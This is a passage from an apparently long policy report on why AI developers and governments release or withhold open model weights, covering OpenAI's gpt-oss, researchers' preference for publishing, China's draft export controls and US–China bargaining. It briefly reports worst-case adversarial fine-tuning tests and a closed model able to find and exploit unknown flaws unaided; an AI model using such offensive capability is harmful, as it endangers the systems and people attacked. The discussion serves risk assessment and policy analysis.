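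Timing also affected the comparison for gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. If OpenAI had published then, DeepSeek's model would have been the only one of the three rivals available for comparison. By this standard, a developer's model will become safer if the developer waits for competitors to release theirs, even if the model itself doesn't change.

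Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the comparison with rivals, because a series of small steps could otherwise bring open models to High or beyond. OpenAI considered both, and gpt-oss passed both tests, so the comparison was not decisive. It would be decisive if a model had crossed the fixed threshold and its developer still wanted to publish it.

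### After gpt-oss

OpenAI has released little of comparable importance since. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from the originals to check content against a written policy. In August 2026 it still used gpt-oss-120b as a test model when it presented its own chip (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). 智东西's *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！GPT-6.1价格打骨折，被曝要融资超2000亿* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI opened the software around its coding agent, Codex, which is code rather than weights.

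The company signed the open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. OpenAI's published list of its releases from 9 July to 4 November has nine entries, none described as an open-weight model. As of December 2026, sixteen months after its release, gpt-oss-120b therefore appears to be OpenAI's strongest general language model with open weights.

The gap between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models has become very wide. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched as its flagship on 3 September 2026, can take in about 1.05 million tokens at once, according to 吴 (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, a report for the Xinhua news agency. The limit for gpt-oss is 128,000. The difference in hacking ability matters more. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit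 them without a person guiding each step. Even after harmful training, gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network without hints.

The danger of releasing Astra's weights would now be enough to justify keeping them private, and Sutskever's 2023 prediction seems to have come true. Because OpenAI's safety and business reasons both favour withholding its flagship, its conduct with Astra doesn't show which it would follow if they conflicted.

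A smaller model would be more revealing. OpenAI could train one that is better than gpt-oss, put it through the same worst-case test and publish it if it stayed below High. OpenAI may have decided that this was not worth the lost sales, or it may have tried and found the result too dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell which. The second explanation is possible because Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

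### What OpenAI would bring to an agreement

OpenAI's return to open weights looks like a weak commercial commitment. The company released gpt-oss after DeepSeek had shown that others would meet the demand for open models. The release revealed few secrets, and no comparable model has followed. Altman may well believe in openness, but his belief did not change the company's policy during the years when keeping its models closed worked well.

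A developer like OpenAI should be easy to bring into an agreement on dangerous models, provided its rivals join. OpenAI already withholds its most dangerous model. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba held back models above a certain level, OpenAI would lose much of its reason to publish one, and nobody would have to pay it to hold back.

As with Meta, the other parties would therefore gain little from OpenAI's signature. They would also notice that a limit on open releases hurts companies that rely on them and helps a company that sells access. OpenAI could ease the resulting suspicion by offering to spend money or give up an advantage. It could, for example, run its worst-case test on every party's models at its own expense and publish all the results, including those that cleared a competitor's model for release. This would be useful because Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity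 to run the test on all the models they compared.

The agreement would be most fragile if one strong developer stayed outside it. Each powerful open model from that developer would give OpenAI a commercial reason to release its own, as in 2025, and would also lower the marginal risk of doing so. An agreement that defined danger relative to existing models would then permit OpenAI's release just when OpenAI most wanted to make it. A fixed limit on danger would still forbid the release, but complying would mean continuing to lose customers to the outsider.

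## Openness as a way to hire and keep researchers

In 2016, OpenAI's founders gave hiring as one of their reasons for openness. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people publish what they find, and some would rather not work for a company that keeps their results secret. A company may therefore publish because its staff want it to, even if its managers don't care about openness. Its commitment is still commercial, since publishing helps it hire and keep researchers, but it depends partly on those researchers' principles.

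### Why scientists expect to publish

*The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of this expectation. It describes four norms that scientists learn from each other and enforce. Three of them require scientists to judge a claim without regard to who made it, keep private interests from influencing their work, and doubt everything until they have tested it. The fourth, which Merton called "communism", is that scientific findings are common property. Every discovery builds on earlier ones, so the discoverer has no special right to control how others use it. The discoverer's reward is recognition, which is why scientists fight so bitterly over who found something first.

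Under this norm, secrecy is an offence. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, a brilliant English scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. Cavendish had no ulterior motive, yet the writer Aldous Huxley thought him selfish and anti-social.

Merton held that scientists follow these norms because they believe them right as well as useful. But he saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually virtuous people. Scientists gain recognition by publishing, so one who only wants to be famous will publish as eagerly as one who wants to benefit humanity. An employer can't easily tell the two apart until it offers them something else in exchange for not publishing.

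### What biologists gave up for the right to publish

If researchers value publishing, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. But a company whose staff publish may also hear about outside discoveries sooner, become more productive and share the gains with its researchers through higher pay. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to find out which effect was larger.

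Comparing the salaries of different people would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a star biologist can choose between $80,000 at a company that lets her publish and $100,000 at one that does not. A weaker biologist has only one offer, for $75,000 at a company that forbids publishing. Someone who compared her $80,000 offer with his $75,000 offer would conclude that open companies pay more, even though she would give up $20,000 a year to publish.

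Stern therefore compared several offers made to the same person. In simplified form, his equation is

log(salary) = *a* + *b* × *P* + other features of the offer,

where *P* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it does not. Each person has their own *a*, which absorbs talent and anything else that stays the same across that person's offers. The number *b* then measures how much less, or more, the same person is offered where publishing is allowed.

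In 1998 and 1999 Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. He found them at four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website for biologists. The 107 people who answered had 223 job offers. After he removed jobs outside research and people with only one offer, he was left with 66 biologists who had 166 offers from companies, government laboratories, medical centres and universities. The main salary analysis used 123 of these offers, with an average salary of about $62,000.

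Converted from logarithms into percentages, his estimates are as follows.

| What Stern compared | Salary where publishing is allowed |
|---|---|
| Offers to different people | 3% higher, easily due to chance |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower |
| The same, adjusted for promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options | 21% lower |
| The same, adjusted for type of employer as well | 16% lower |
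| The same, without university jobs | 13% lower |

Stern rounds the main result to 25%. Jobs that let biologists continue their existing research also paid less. When he asked people to rank their offers, only 16 of 53 said the best-paid offer also gave them the most freedom to choose projects.

The 25% figure is well known but shaky. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the roughly ten offers that did not. The last figure in the table, which is the most relevant to companies, is only marginally significant. Jobs that forbid publishing may also be duller or riskier in ways the survey missed, and employers would have to pay extra for that too. Stern called the sample small and warned that biologists might be an extreme case. His study is decent evidence that these biologists valued the right to publish, but it can't establish how much AI researchers value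 it today.

An average also hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

In a related study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a company can keep its research secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. But abler scientists tended to care more about publishing, so the company would probably end up with a weaker team. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real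 offers.

### Recruiting at OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Elon Musk by email that giving AI away might be dangerous. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, forwarded it to colleagues. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces Ilya Sutskever's reply, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Sutskever worried that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it need not share the science. But he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public post about the lawsuit, but ended the quotation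 just before the words about recruitment.

Sutskever was writing privately, so he had little reason to make openness sound more calculating than it was. He expected OpenAI's openness to end and already had a safety reason for ending it, which researchers who joined because of that openness might have wanted to know.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told 于 (2023) in an interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that DeepSeek could publish most of its training results and still run a business. He hoped that even small apps could use large models cheaply, and did not want a few people and companies to monopolise them. High-Flyer, his hedge fund, funded DeepSeek, so he didn't need to please outside investors.

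In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang was asked how the company could protect itself if it gave its innovations away. He answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection, because others catch up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that publishing earns a company respect. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not become closed.

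This is a coherent reason for a company to publish. If competitors can copy any model within months, the people who will build the next one are worth more than the model. But when the interviewer asked how DeepSeek would remain researchers' first choice, Liang said the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and he did not mention openness.

Liang also said that open source and published papers "do not cost us anything", but DeepSeek now has more revenue to lose. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting put this year's revenue from business customers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, apparently from selling access to the models. Companies that run the models on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang nevertheless told the investors that DeepSeek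 was likely to keep its most advanced models open. This is some evidence that he believes in openness on principle, although he also argued that it is compatible with making money.

DeepSeek uses more than openness to keep its staff. According to the minutes, employees can spend at least half their time on research they choose. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that investors had to promise not to recruit DeepSeek's employees. Leodex's *DeepSeek closes $7.4B funding round with employee non-poaching clause* reports that the company raised the money mainly to give existing employees shares and stock options. If so, Liang expected some of his researchers to leave for money.

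Other Chinese developers seem to have similar motives. In the podcast *The reasons to open-source and the future of AI bootstrapping* (2026), Tiezhen Wang, who used to work for Hugging Face, says that the developers of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax use openness partly to recruit talent.

### When laboratories tighten the rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One former researcher said that being unable to publish was a career killer. DeepMind still publishes many papers, so the change mainly affected the work that competitors would most like to read.

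Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, set up Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, and has said that he made open research a condition of taking the job. He later became the best-known defender of open models inside a large company. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an extra review of FAIR's papers, and that LeCun had talked of resigning partly because of it.

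LeCun announced his departure the following month, but it is unclear how much openness had to do with it. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left to start a company that would try another approach. Meta had also reorganised its AI work that year. His departure does show how little one researcher can achieve by leaving, since Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights five months later.

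Lin Junyang's resignation as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026 is poor evidence that researchers leave when openness is under threat. Qwen was then among the most widely used families of open models, and people wondered whether Alibaba was about to close it. But press accounts connected the resignation with a reorganisation of the team, and Alibaba said it would continue to publish models.

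### What staff add to a commercial commitment

Researchers who care about openness can keep a company open for longer than its sales alone would justify. Suppose a laboratory employs 200 researchers who would each want $1 million a year to work in secret but accept $750,000 if they can publish. Openness saves the laboratory $50 million a year. If closing would bring in an extra $30 million a year, the laboratory should stay open. If closing would bring in an extra $500 million, the salary savings would be too small to change the decision.

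The example uses Stern's 25%, which may be quite wrong for AI. It also assumes that researchers who care about publishing would give it up for enough money. If some would refuse almost any offer, the laboratory would lose them, and a project may depend on a handful of such people.

Using openness to hire and keep researchers complicates a coordination agreement, because managers sign the agreement but researchers might leave over it. If a government offered a company chips or money to withhold a model's weights, the managers could accept gladly, but the researchers would get nothing they wanted. Some might see the offer as proof that safety was a pretext. The researchers would probably respond better to test results they could check themselves, and to a promise to publish the weights if the danger turned out to be small.

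Not all researchers push for openness. The employees who petitioned the US government in July 2026 wanted help with pacing AI development. A company with many such employees might recruit more easily if it withheld a dangerous model.

Higher pay is the most obvious of three changes that would weaken researchers' leverage over their employer. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more to join its new laboratory, and some accepted. Someone with strong principles might refuse, but Sauermann and Roach found that people who care more about money want less extra pay in return for giving up publishing, and offers like these attract such people.

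A company can also replace its staff gradually without dismissing anyone, because people who dislike secrecy will leave and people who don't mind it will apply. DeepSeek has hired mostly recent graduates, and Liang says he looks for people who share the company's values. Hiring this way preserves a culture of openness while the founder wants one, but a founder who changed his mind could use the same method to build a different culture within a few years.

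Researchers can demand openness because another laboratory will offer it, so the change that matters most for an agreement is several employers becoming less open at once. By the time DeepMind tightened its rules, OpenAI had already stopped explaining how it built its best models, so moving there would not have helped an unhappy researcher. Universities remained an option, but few can afford to train a frontier model.

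A company that withholds a model alone may therefore lose staff to its competitors, but the risk is much smaller if they withhold theirs too. An agreement would therefore reduce the staff losses that come from complying with it. However, a company that stayed outside the agreement could gain staff. If five equally attractive laboratories each employed 20 excellent researchers who insist on openness, and four of them stopped releasing weights, the fifth could hire up to 80 more. This would make it a hold-out, a party that gains more from refusing as others join. In practice it could not absorb everyone, and many researchers would not move to another country, but even ten of them might be very valuable.

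Employers also have to be careful about how they coordinate. In 2006 Google asked Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, for his blessing before hiring a former Apple engineer, and offered to drop the matter if he objected, according to correspondence also reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. The US Justice Department later sued both companies and several others over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. If laboratories agreed on what their researchers may publish, the researchers could complain that their employers were again colluding against them. An agreement that covered only the weights of models that failed a danger test would be easier to defend, particularly if a government had approved it.

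### Papers without weights

Companies could try to satisfy their researchers by letting them publish papers while withholding the weights. Merton's account suggests that this could work for many of them, because scientists gain recognition by announcing discoveries, which they can do in a paper. The biologists in Stern's study also wanted to publish in journals. None of these studies included questions about releasing a finished product.

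The best evidence from AI is DeepMind's history. For years it attracted leading researchers while publishing papers about systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, but not the trained networks. The complaints that the Financial Times reported came after DeepMind had restricted the papers, which suggests that papers mattered more to its staff than weights did. But people who cared most about weights may never have joined DeepMind, so a company that has always published them, such as DeepSeek, could find it harder to keep researchers if it stopped.

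Whether papers alone satisfy a researcher depends on why they want to publish. Sauermann and Roach make a similar point about patents, which may satisfy scientists who want recognition but not those who value open disclosure for its own sake. An engineer who invents a cheaper way to run models, and enjoys seeing others adopt it, can be content with a paper that explains the method. Someone who wants a hospital in a poor country to own a capable model will not be, because the hospital needs the weights to run it.

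Papers can also be dangerous if they help others replicate the model the company is withholding, as several groups did with GPT-2. A detailed paper does limited harm if every organisation that could afford the training has signed the agreement. If one has not, the company would need to leave out the steps that produce the dangerous ability, or delay the paper.

Publication delays matter to researchers because someone else may publish first and get the credit. A shared waiting period would reduce this risk only among the companies that observed it. Laboratories could reduce it further by depositing a dated, sealed copy of each delayed paper with a third party, so that the researcher could later prove who was first. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed notes for this purpose since the eighteenth century.

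## Governments that promote open weights: China and the United States

DeepSeek publishes its models partly to attract researchers, but the Chinese government also wants Chinese models to spread. Officials who care little about users' freedom and earn nothing from a model may still support openness because it makes other countries rely on their technology or helps domestic companies cope with a shortage of chips. The Chinese and American governments have both put reasons of this kind in writing.

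### China's policy on open source

The 14th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2021, encouraged companies to open up their software source code and hardware designs. ChatGPT came out more than a year later, so the drafters were mostly thinking of ordinary software. Chinese leaders now apply the phrase "open source and openness" to AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase to a 2017 national AI plan.

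In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into most of the economy. The council called for communities that share models, tools and datasets, and for open-source projects with international influence. It also encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits. A month earlier, the government had released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for cross-border open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology.

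The word "non-sensitive" allowed for limits, and so did Xi Jinping's speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi said that countries must encourage open source, but his next point was about security and control, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Some listeners concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster instead infers from the remarks on security that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

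### What China gains

Open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba have spread Chinese technology around the world. Webster suggests that their users may come to think better of China and may buy more from Chinese cloud companies. If a bank in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, the developer earns nothing, but the bank's engineers learn to use Chinese tools and write programs designed for a Chinese model. If enough companies do the same, Chinese conventions become the standard. A government can therefore want a developer to release a model openly even when the developer would rather not.

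Openness also helps Chinese developers cope with a shortage of chips. American export controls keep the best AI chips out of China, so developers there must divide a limited supply between training models and serving customers. Suppose a company has 10,000 advanced chips and needs 7,000 to train its next model. If serving all its customers would take 8,000, the remaining 3,000 chips can serve fewer than half of those customers. If the company publishes the weights, foreign hosts can serve the rest on chips it could not have bought. Moonshot was in roughly this position when demand for Kimi K3 forced it to turn away new subscribers.

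A third benefit goes to Chinese chipmakers. Huawei will sell few AI chips unless popular models run well on them, and open weights let its engineers adapt their software to a model without waiting for the developer. Every Chinese hospital or ministry that wants to run the model on its own premises is then a possible buyer of Huawei's chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen the number format of its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. This argument is much weaker outside China, since the Brazilian bank will probably buy from Nvidia.

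For officials who resent the chip controls, Webster adds a motive closer to retaliation. Capable open models that are cheap to run threaten American companies' business of selling closed models at high prices.

All of these benefits depend on circumstances. A country with plenty of chips would need foreign hosts less, and one with the world's best models might prefer to sell them. By the test this report applies to developers, the Chinese government's support for openness is closer to a commercial commitment than a principled one, though it hopes to gain mostly influence and independence rather than profit.

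### The American plan

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House argues that open models let start-ups avoid depending on one provider, companies and government agencies keep sensitive data in-house, and academics run experiments that need access to the weights. It adds that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that America therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values".

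The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models. The government was to support open models, mainly by making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power and by helping small businesses adopt the models. Some funding followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged about $150 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science.

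The US government's most forceful step in 2026 concerned closed models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes a June order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

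Such an order works only on a model that the developer hosts. American export rules have also tended not to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of weights from very large models, but exempted any that were already public, and the Trump administration withdrew the whole rule four months later. The American government therefore encourages developers to publish weights, while relying in an emergency on orders that don't work once the weights are published. These policies are compatible as long as the strongest models stay closed, as they mostly have in America.

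### What Beijing has considered restricting

The Chinese government has considered blocking releases of weights and has proposed rules that would give it influence over those decisions, but there is no public report that it has blocked a release.

In May 2026 Chinese legal experts discussed a three-tier system. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be restricted to use within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, according to The Straits Times. This was advice from scholars, and the government has not adopted it.

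The same article, citing three unnamed people, reports that the commerce ministry then held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of them said that the discussion covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported the same day that outside analysts thought a change might be imminent.

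Webster infers that officials had not thought the risk of open releases unacceptable until then, because they could certainly have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He doubts that they fear dissidents with open models, because going online in China involves identity checks and surveillance, and the best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to China itself would change their minds. In July, American and British government testers rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. Webster's inference is sensible, but officials may have allowed the releases only because they were slow to decide, as the meetings suggest.

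On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the details in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details from an account linked to the state broadcaster.

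| What a company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Installs a restricted model abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic on the company's own overseas cloud |
| Exports a model trained on the state's "core data" | Banned |
| Exports technology for generating malicious code with AI | Banned |
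| Exports technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |

This draft treats open publication as an export, but the ministry promises to approve it almost as soon as a company applies. The spokesperson presented this as support for open source. The draft would still change the developers' position, because officials would learn of a release beforehand and could later attach conditions to the licence without creating a new procedure.

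Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on it. On MOFCOM's form, they must give the recipient, destination and expected price, which makes sense for a sale but not for a file anyone can download for free. According to Stan, the state-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and obtained the right to publish their technology and license it abroad.

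The automatic licence presumably doesn't cover banned technology, so a great deal depends on what the ministries count as banned. The draft bans the export of AI for writing malicious code and restricts the export of AI for finding vulnerabilities, but a strong general coding model can do both to some extent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was free to download in the week of the announcement (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

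For large models the draft also sets numerical limits. By Stan's account, these are more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. The first would catch few Chinese models at present. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on that token. Alibaba's latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, uses 71 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the limit only after about

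10^26 ÷ (6 × 71 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens.

Alibaba has not published the actual number of training tokens, but it reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Qwen4-Max does, however, exceed the size limit, with 2.4 trillion total parameters.

The top-ten limit has the same weakness as Meta's practice of withholding its best model, because a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous. The spokesperson also promised to take technology off the list once it is no longer advanced. That policy would help protect a national lead but is a poor way to contain a danger, so the draft seems to serve both purposes.

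### Alibaba closes its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, the day after the consultation ended, and did not publish its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba will soon release smaller versions with open weights.

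The decision returned Alibaba to its usual practice of publishing its smaller models and selling its largest. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) notes that Alibaba had released open weights for only one earlier model in the Max line, Qwen3.8-Max in August.

Only the timing and the July report of talks between Alibaba and the commerce ministry suggest official pressure. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, which is the same size, a month after those talks became public. The draft offers automatic licences for open releases, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already cleared the registration. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Officials may have asked Alibaba for something they did not ask of Moonshot, but nobody has reported it.

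Danger is not a convincing reason for withholding Qwen4-Max either. Alibaba had removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills, as Moonshot had for K3.1, and had added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Qwen4-Max led on only four of the 16 published benchmarks that PyTorchKR counts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, which anyone could already download. Publishing Qwen4-Max would probably have added little risk, at least in the skills these benchmarks measure.

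The remaining explanation is money, although Alibaba's launch post gave no reason for withholding the weights. Alibaba is a large cloud company and can serve its own customers, whereas Moonshot needs other companies' machines. If Alibaba had published the weights, rival hosts could have sold the same model without paying for its development. Smaller open models still bring programmers to Qwen, some of whom will later pay for the flagship.

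Chinese companies thus follow the state's encouragement to publish when it suits them. The government praises open source every year, yet Alibaba did not publish its best model, and no official is known to have complained. Moonshot and DeepSeek kept publishing, but each had its own reasons, so this is poor evidence that they were obeying the state. No company has yet been ordered not to publish, but few would expect Alibaba or Moonshot to defy such an order.

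### The dispute over distillation

American officials also dispute how much of Chinese open models' ability comes from American closed models. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) without permission. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got the outputs. They describe resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers shared.

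The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than acting on the government's orders. They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The volume they cite, billions of tokens since late 2024, neither confirms nor refutes that claim. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. But developers use distilled text mostly in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. A small amount of very good text can matter a lot in those stages.

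A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents gives outside support for the claim that distillation is widespread. The review, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated methods and a wish to offset the chip controls. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

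The Chinese government rejected the accusation, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. In July, its commerce ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, as quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That may well be true, but the two cases differ. A company that distils a model published by its developer under a licence that allows this has not evaded any restrictions.

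The origin of an ability matters more to an agreement on dangerous models than who was wronged. If an American company sells access to a model with a new and dangerous ability, a competitor may be able to copy part of that ability into a model that anyone can download. Limits on publishing weights would then need to cover distilled models, and American companies would have to watch their customers more closely. American officials could ask the Chinese government to stop the resellers. Compliance would be easier to check than a promise about research, because the companies whose models are being copied can see the traffic.

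### What Trump and Xi discussed

The two governments had a limited basis for further agreement. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but did not explain what these were. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the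 written statements released after the talks.

Neither government announced anything that would limit the publication of weights, set a level of danger above which developers must withhold a model, or require tests before release. Keeping humans involved in military decisions concerns how armies use AI, not who can download it. The incident channel might help after a dangerous release, but by then the weights would already have been widely copied.

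The Chinese commerce ministry has come closer to addressing the subject than either president. While explaining the draft export controls, its spokesperson proposed dialogue with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. American officials could take up those risks in the new dialogue without asking China to abandon its support for open source.

### Bargaining when a government is involved

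A Chinese developer cannot reliably promise something that its government opposes. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, although both companies had agreed to the sale. If Moonshot promised an American rival that it would withhold its next model, Chinese officials who thought the promise harmed China could undo it in the same way. American developers face this risk too, as Anthropic found in June. An agreement between companies therefore needs at least the tacit consent of their governments.

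Official support would also help because companies can't bind their competitors. If Moonshot alone agreed to withhold dangerous models, DeepSeek or Z.ai could take its users. A Chinese rule would bind all of them, and the draft export controls already contain most of the necessary procedure. The ministries would only have to replace the automatic licence with a safety test for models above a fixed level of danger. The American government has no comparable procedure for open weights. It would probably need a new law, which developers might challenge in court as a limit on speech. China might therefore be able to keep a promise to withhold dangerous models more easily than America could.

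The most obvious thing the American side could offer is chips. With more of them, Moonshot could serve its own customers and would have one less reason to publish its weights. But the same chips can also train stronger models. Even an offer of chips less suited to training can go wrong. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and it was better suited to running models than to training them. In 2025 the American government blocked its sale, then allowed it in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators responded by questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. A developer may badly want American chips while Chinese officials would rather it bought from Huawei, so negotiators would have to find out whether they are meeting the developer's wishes or the government's.

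Access to markets may be the better offer, because a government can withdraw it. American officials could let Moonshot's contracts with hosting companies continue, one year at a time, as long as Moonshot kept its dangerous models private. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, and such contracts may be one of them.

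China would also want compensation for its lost influence. Its commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, so sharing AI is part of its diplomacy. China could keep much of that influence by offering those countries cheap access through an API, which the draft rules do not restrict. Some of them would object to depending on servers in China.

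The legal experts' compromise of restricting the most sensitive models to use within China would fail, because hundreds or thousands of Chinese companies would have the weights and any of them could leak them. Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, and they were on the public internet in about a week.

Compliance would also be awkward to check. The Chinese draft does not control API access, so foreign testers could use an API to examine an unreleased model. But the most informative test for an open model is to retrain it to be harmful, as OpenAI tried with gpt-oss. Testers would need the weights or nearly equivalent access, and sending a restricted model's weights to a laboratory abroad would count as an export. Chinese researchers could run the test in China with foreign observers present, or the ministry could add safety testing to the activities that receive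 an automatic licence.

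## The arguments from spreading power and from public scrutiny

The Chinese and American governments promote open weights mainly for national advantage. Many researchers and campaigners support open weights because they believe publishing models makes people safer. Some fear what a few companies could do with a powerful AI that nobody else has, and others think outsiders will find dangers that a developer has missed. Both arguments depend partly on factual claims, so evidence could change their supporters' minds. An agreement could also offer these supporters something other than money.

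### What Mozilla's signatories agreed on

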